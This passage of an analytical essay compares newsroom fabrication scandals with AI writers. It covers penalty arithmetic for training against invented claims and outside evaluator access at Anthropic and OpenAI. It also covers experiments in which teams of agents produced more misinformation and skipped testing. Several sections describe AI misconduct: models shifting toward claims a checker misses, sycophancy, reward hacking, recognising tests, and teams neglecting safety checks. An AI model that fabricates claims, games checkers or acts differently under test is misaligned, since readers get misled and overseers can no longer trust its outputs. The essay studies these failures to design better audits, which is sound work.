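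The rule does not protect against a source that may itself be false. Mashable and Fast Company followed up Wired's article about weddings in Minecraft, so a model that searched the web could have found three publications describing couples nobody had verified. Hobbs and Hinson's system counts evidence with a shared origin only once, which is the right principle. But they switched off web searches for the benchmark, so their results do not show how well the system recognises a shared origin. If an event has no independent records, somebody still has to telephone a person who was there.

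Claims that something does not exist pose a different problem, because there may be no passage to cite. *GANDR* (2026) tested an AI auditor for legal answers against two legally trained annotators. The auditor found 87.5 percent of the claims the annotators considered doubtful, and 80 percent of its warnings were justified. But *GANDR* acknowledges that its categories do not handle claims of nonexistence well, such as a statement that no court has ruled on a question. Forbes faced the same problem with Jukt Micronics and solved it by looking where a real company would have left records.

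### How large a penalty has to be

Der Spiegel's commission proposed random audits mainly to deter reporters from inventing things. A model in training does not need to anticipate an audit to be affected by it, because training changes the model in response to the rewards and penalties it receives. How well audits discourage fabrication therefore depends on how often they catch it and how large the penalty is compared with the reward for undetected fabrication.

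Suppose that a false claim adds *g* to a text's reward. The trainer catches it with probability *p* and then subtracts a penalty *F*. As with a reporter paid by traffic, the average penalty has to exceed the gain, so training discourages the claim only if

*F* > *g*/*p*

If *g* is 0.2 and *p* is 1 percent, the penalty must exceed 20. Taking back the 0.2 whenever the trainer catches the claim lowers the threshold only to 19.8. By comparison, Wei and colleagues' simulated prosecutors could earn at most 1 from a trial, and the penalty for each type of unacceptable strategy was 0.3.

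A large but rare penalty is also a poor training signal. If the trainer has a 1 percent chance of catching each text with false claims, the chance that it catches none in a batch of 64 is 0.99^64, or about 53 percent. Such a batch would train the model to make up claims. Developers often cap extreme rewards to keep training stable, and if the cap were 10, no allowed penalty would be large enough in this example.

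It is usually better to raise *p*. If an automated checker examines every claim and catches 67 percent of the false ones, the penalty needs to exceed only about 0.3. That figure ignores false alarms, which penalise true claims as well. If the checker wrongly flags a share *f* of true claims, what matters is the difference between the two rates:

*F* > *g*/(*p* − *f*)

With *f* at 11 percent, the threshold is 0.2/0.56, or about 0.36. Each true claim then loses about 0.04 on average, which might teach the model to leave out some true statements. If the checker flags true and false claims equally often, *p* − *f* is zero and no penalty is large enough to work.

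A model can misstate a fact from its source or invent a detail the source doesn't contain. Suppose a post about a bombing could gain the same reward from a wrong death toll or an invented remark by a bystander. A checker that compares the post with the news article would often catch the wrong death toll, but if it checks only numbers, as El and Zou's judge did, it would miss the remark. Training would then reduce wrong death tolls but still reward invented remarks, so the measured error rate could fall while fabrication increased.

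There is some evidence that training shifts behaviour in this way. When a filter removed false claims about bookings, Williams and colleagues' chatbot switched to a tactic that the filter was less likely to catch. Claas Relotius also set his articles in places where few people could contradict him. He chose those places deliberately, but a model could learn to make claims that are hard to check because training still rewards the ones the checker misses.

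One remedy is to penalise any factual claim without a source that the checker can open, even if the claim is true. The trainer then only has to detect a missing source, which is easier than detecting a lie. But a checker may overlook a source that exists. *Beyond fabrication* warns that failing to verify a claim is not evidence that it is false, and its rule-based program missed nearly half of the traceable numbers. A harsh penalty based on that program would punish a lot of accurate work.

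An audit of a model already in use affects it only if somebody then retrains, restricts or withdraws it. Random audits can still measure how often the model fabricates. If auditors who can recognise fabrication find none in 300 randomly chosen answers, the true rate is probably below 1 percent, because a 1 percent rate would produce such a clean sample only about 5 percent of the time. For Relotius, what mattered was the chance that an audit would catch one man at least once. A model that writes millions of answers can mislead thousands of people even if its fabrication rate is well below 1 percent.

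### Who pays for a false statement

The risk of losing their careers presumably deters many reporters from fabricating, and those reporters never appear in a case study. A penalty during training can change a model, but after training, any fine, lost sale or damaged reputation falls on a person or a company. That could be the developer that trained the model, the deployer that built it into a product, or the publisher that printed the text.

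The courts provide the clearest examples. Hobbs and Hinson cite Damien Charlotin's public database, which by November 2026 listed 2,292 cases involving invented or suspect AI content in more than 40 countries. In one, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $5,000 over a citation to a nonexistent case. In another, a federal court sanctioned three lawyers after their firm's AI tool produced nine citations, eight of them fictitious. In September 2026, the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit proposed requiring a person to verify the citations and quotations in any filing prepared with generative AI.

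In these examples, the courts punished the lawyers who relied on the software, not the companies that built it. That is reasonable in one respect, since a lawyer can look up nine citations in an afternoon. The opposing side is also likely to catch errors, because it has the skill and motive to check. Yet new cases continue to appear, perhaps because many lawyers don't know about the risk or don't think checking every citation is worth the trouble until one turns out to be false.

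Sanctions can also miss the responsible party. GIJN's *The Rise of AI-Generated 'News' and Fake Journalists* describes how the site Futurism investigated Brown Brothers Media, which had published thousands of articles under more than 50 author personas. After Futurism contacted the company, it deleted dozens of the profiles and articles but kept publishing AI-generated stories under "editorial team" bylines or the names of real people. An invented author has no reputation to lose, and the company could easily replace the byline.

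The cost of a fault should probably fall on whoever can most easily prevent it. A publisher can check an article before printing it but can't change what the developer rewarded. If a developer adds a reward for clicks or thumbs-up and the model invents more as a result, fining thousands of users separately is a slow way to influence that decision. Users may also never discover the falsehood and be harmed by acting on it. No study appears to have compared how different ways of assigning this cost affect the accuracy of AI writers.

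### Complaints that reach somebody other than the writer

Complaints exposed Jayson Blair because Macarena Hernandez knew whom to call at The New York Times. Most of the people he wrote about didn't complain, and people an AI writes about are even less likely to. Juanita Anguiano, one of Blair's subjects, could at least have come across his article. Someone misquoted by a chatbot in a private conversation can't see the answer, and the user who does see it may not know what that person really said.

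Relotius answered an expert reader's criticism so graciously that she believed him, and his editors never heard about it. A user who objects to a chatbot's answer in the conversation is also complaining to the writer, and the chatbot may give in when the user is wrong or stand by a claim it cannot support. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) tested two models that could use tools to check their work. One, from the Qwen family, made unsupported final claims in 33 of 512 cases. It repaired all 33 when it received evidence that ruled the claim out, and none when the check returned no information. A complaint with evidence can therefore correct an answer, but only for the user who already had the evidence.

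A separate complaints office could do more with an AI writer than Der Spiegel's could with a reporter. If the user agrees to share the conversation, staff can see the exact question and answer, then ask the model the same question a hundred more times to check whether the fault is common. They can also search for similar answers given to other people and send those people a correction. To do this, the office needs access to the records, the authority to get the model changed, and independence from the team whose success depends on users returning.

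Colleagues' doubts matter at least as much as readers' complaints. Two dozen people at The Washington Post discussed their suspicions about "Jimmy's World", and OpenAI staff worried about sycophancy before the April 2025 launch. An office that takes complaints only from customers would miss both groups' concerns.

### When an answer has only one reader

Outsiders had a chance to catch the reporters because the articles were published and anyone could read them without permission. The Toledo Blade noticed Cooke's false biography, Forbes looked for Jukt Micronics, and Michele Anderson recognised that Relotius had invented parts of her town.

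Suppose one reader in 1,000 would recognise a falsehood and report it to somebody who could act. An article with 5,000 readers would have about a 99 percent chance (1 − 0.999^5,000) of attracting at least one report, while an AI answer with a single reader would have a 0.1 percent chance. Even if a model gives the same false answer to 5,000 people, no rival can collect and compare all the answers, and the readers' reports may look like unrelated complaints if the wording differs each time.

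Outsiders can audit a public AI product by asking it their own questions. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) did this, without depending on Reddit's cooperation, for Reddit Answers, which generates replies from posts on the discussion site. Two automated checkers examined 2,000 claims. One flagged 28.8 percent as unsupported and the other 11.0 percent, but only 8.7 percent were flagged by both. The checkers disagreed too much to establish the true rate, although both flagged a larger share of claims in finance than in any other subject.

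Such an audit covers only the answers to the auditor's questions. Williams and colleagues' chatbot gave harmful advice only to the 2 percent of users who seemed vulnerable, so an auditor who did not write like them would have received sensible advice. Somebody outside the company would need access to real conversations or to the training to find that problem.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

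Anthropic and OpenAI both began admitting outside evaluators in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

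The terms for METR, Apollo and Transluce differ considerably. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) report METR's terms. Apollo and Transluce published their own in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further details from Apollo and OpenAI.

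| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, equipment and workspace | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected evaluations and past transcripts |
| Company's power over the report | No veto, but it can require some redactions | Can request redactions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions, and bars results about internal-only models |

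METR's first results from Anthropic show both the value of this access and its limits. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR also thought the models might plausibly have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning, which suggests that it was not merely repeating the company's view.

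However, readers cannot examine most of the reasoning behind METR's main assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR could state its overall conclusions freely and disclose that there were redactions. Bill Green's report on Cooke was more useful in this respect because it named the editors and described what they knew, so readers could judge whether the conclusion followed.

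Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Gyges quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The concern is fair, since friendship and a small office made it hard for colleagues to question Stephen Glass. METR receives access and free use of models but takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Its public disagreement over the threshold is also some evidence of independence. Gyges's point about revocable access is harder to answer while the arrangement remains voluntary.

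OpenAI's restrictions affect what evaluators can learn from its staff. In September, chief executive Sam Altman promised "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded another research group, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators may ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

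Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI's team for ChatGPT's tone had discussed sycophancy on Slack before the April 2025 launch. An evaluator under the current terms would not have seen that discussion. Mowshowitz also quotes Apollo explaining that it cannot publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects the company from gossip, but it would have kept Vivian Aplin-Brownlee's disbelief in "Jimmy's World" out of Green's report if the Post had declined to confirm it. Apollo may at least disclose that OpenAI refused.

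Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete report. Most of the doubters in newsrooms had no such way to escalate a dispute.

As announced, none of the assessments focuses mainly on whether everyday answers are true or how much of the reward depends on users' approval. Transluce comes closest because it will review tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it. Apollo is investigating whether training encouraged models to subvert control. An evaluator with similar access could compare how often false and accurate answers win to estimate *g* directly instead of guessing 0.2.

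### Naming somebody to answer for the whole

At several of the publications, people assumed that someone else was responsible for accuracy. The same thing can happen now that companies assign parts of a task to several AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model.

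One task was to build a news recommender. The agents received 359 articles, 46 percent of them misinformation, with an artificial view count for each. Their program had to choose 50 articles from a new set of 90. The instructions called for at most 5 percent misinformation and at least 5 million views, which was impossible. Even picking the 50 most-viewed articles would have produced only about 4.3 million views, and 72 percent of those articles would have been misinformation. The agents therefore had to decide how much accuracy to give up for engagement.

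With four of the five models, recommendations from teams of copies contained 12 to 17 percentage points more misinformation than a single agent's. The gap was only 3 points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model. But Mythos Preview had the largest gap in a second task, which involved deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Its teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than a single agent's did. Testing a model alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of copies will behave.

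Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts to find out why. In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the difference between teams and single agents. Each agent tended to look after its own part, much as Der Spiegel's features checker told Moreno that the checker himself was responsible only for normal verification. The explanation is weaker for the news recommender, where only one model showed these behaviours consistently accounting for part of the gap.

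Reviewing each other's work and discussing it in a group chat did not reliably help. In the sepsis task, telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap either. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better and raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 points on average. A written safety specification from the project manager raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32. The combination was also the most reliable remedy for the news recommender, though with Opus 4.6 the team still recommended 8 points more misinformation than a single agent.

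A publisher using several models could copy this arrangement by making one agent, or preferably one editor, responsible for the finished article and able to stop it. That authority is essential, and the Post's doubters and OpenAI's testers lacked it. The experiment tested only Claude models, and its agents had been told about the conflict between views and misinformation. It doesn't show whether a safety lead would still object after training that rewarded the whole team for views, so a publisher should not judge the person or agent in charge of accuracy by traffic.

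### Where auditing a model is easier, and where it is not

Relotius told editors that he had mislaid recordings, but a system for AI writing can automatically save every draft, search and document, so an auditor can compare the final text with what the model had available. Such a log would have shown immediately that the AI tool at Berlingske never received the article it was supposed to summarise. But a log can't always show which source a sentence came from. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who found that inside one model, the decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

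Auditors can also repeat a test on a model. No editor could have asked Cooke to report "Jimmy's World" again without the prospect of a front-page story, but a developer can give a model the same assignment 1,000 times, with and without the source document, and count how often it invents a quote when the document is missing. The developer can also train two copies of the model that differ only in their reward. Comparing them would show how much of the fabrication the reward caused, which the newsroom cases leave unknown.

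Software makes it affordable to check every claim in every article, whereas a magazine like Discover needed days to check one long feature. Hobbs and Hinson describe a panel of ten small models that came within about 2.9 points of a leading model's balanced accuracy for roughly a sixty-fourth of the price. Newsrooms had to choose which articles to examine, and fabricators could exploit that choice, which an automated checker doesn't have to make.

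The main weakness is that the writer and the checker may make the same mistakes. If two checkers each miss 33 percent of unsupported claims and their errors are independent, about 11 percent will get past both. If they miss exactly the same claims, the figure stays at 33 percent. Models trained on similar text may fall somewhere between these two cases, especially when the same model writes, checks and measures the result, as in parts of Wei and colleagues' experiment. The leniency of AI judges makes this worse, because two lenient checkers will tend to let the same claims through.

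The cardiology study is more encouraging because the second judge had rejected three of the five errors that the first checker accepted, and had marked another as unverifiable. A publisher should therefore use checkers that come from different developers and work in different ways, such as a program that searches for exact words alongside a language model that judges meaning. Models can also recognise some tests and behave differently in them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this problem among the limits of testing only a finished model.

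People still have to check some of the claims that every automated checker accepts. Disagreement between checkers helps show where mistakes are likely, but it cannot reveal a mistake they all make. If an editor looked only at disputed claims, training a model against those checkers would reward falsehoods that all of them accept. The editor would have a chance of finding these falsehoods if someone checked a small random sample of the accepted claims by opening the original source or telephoning the person quoted.
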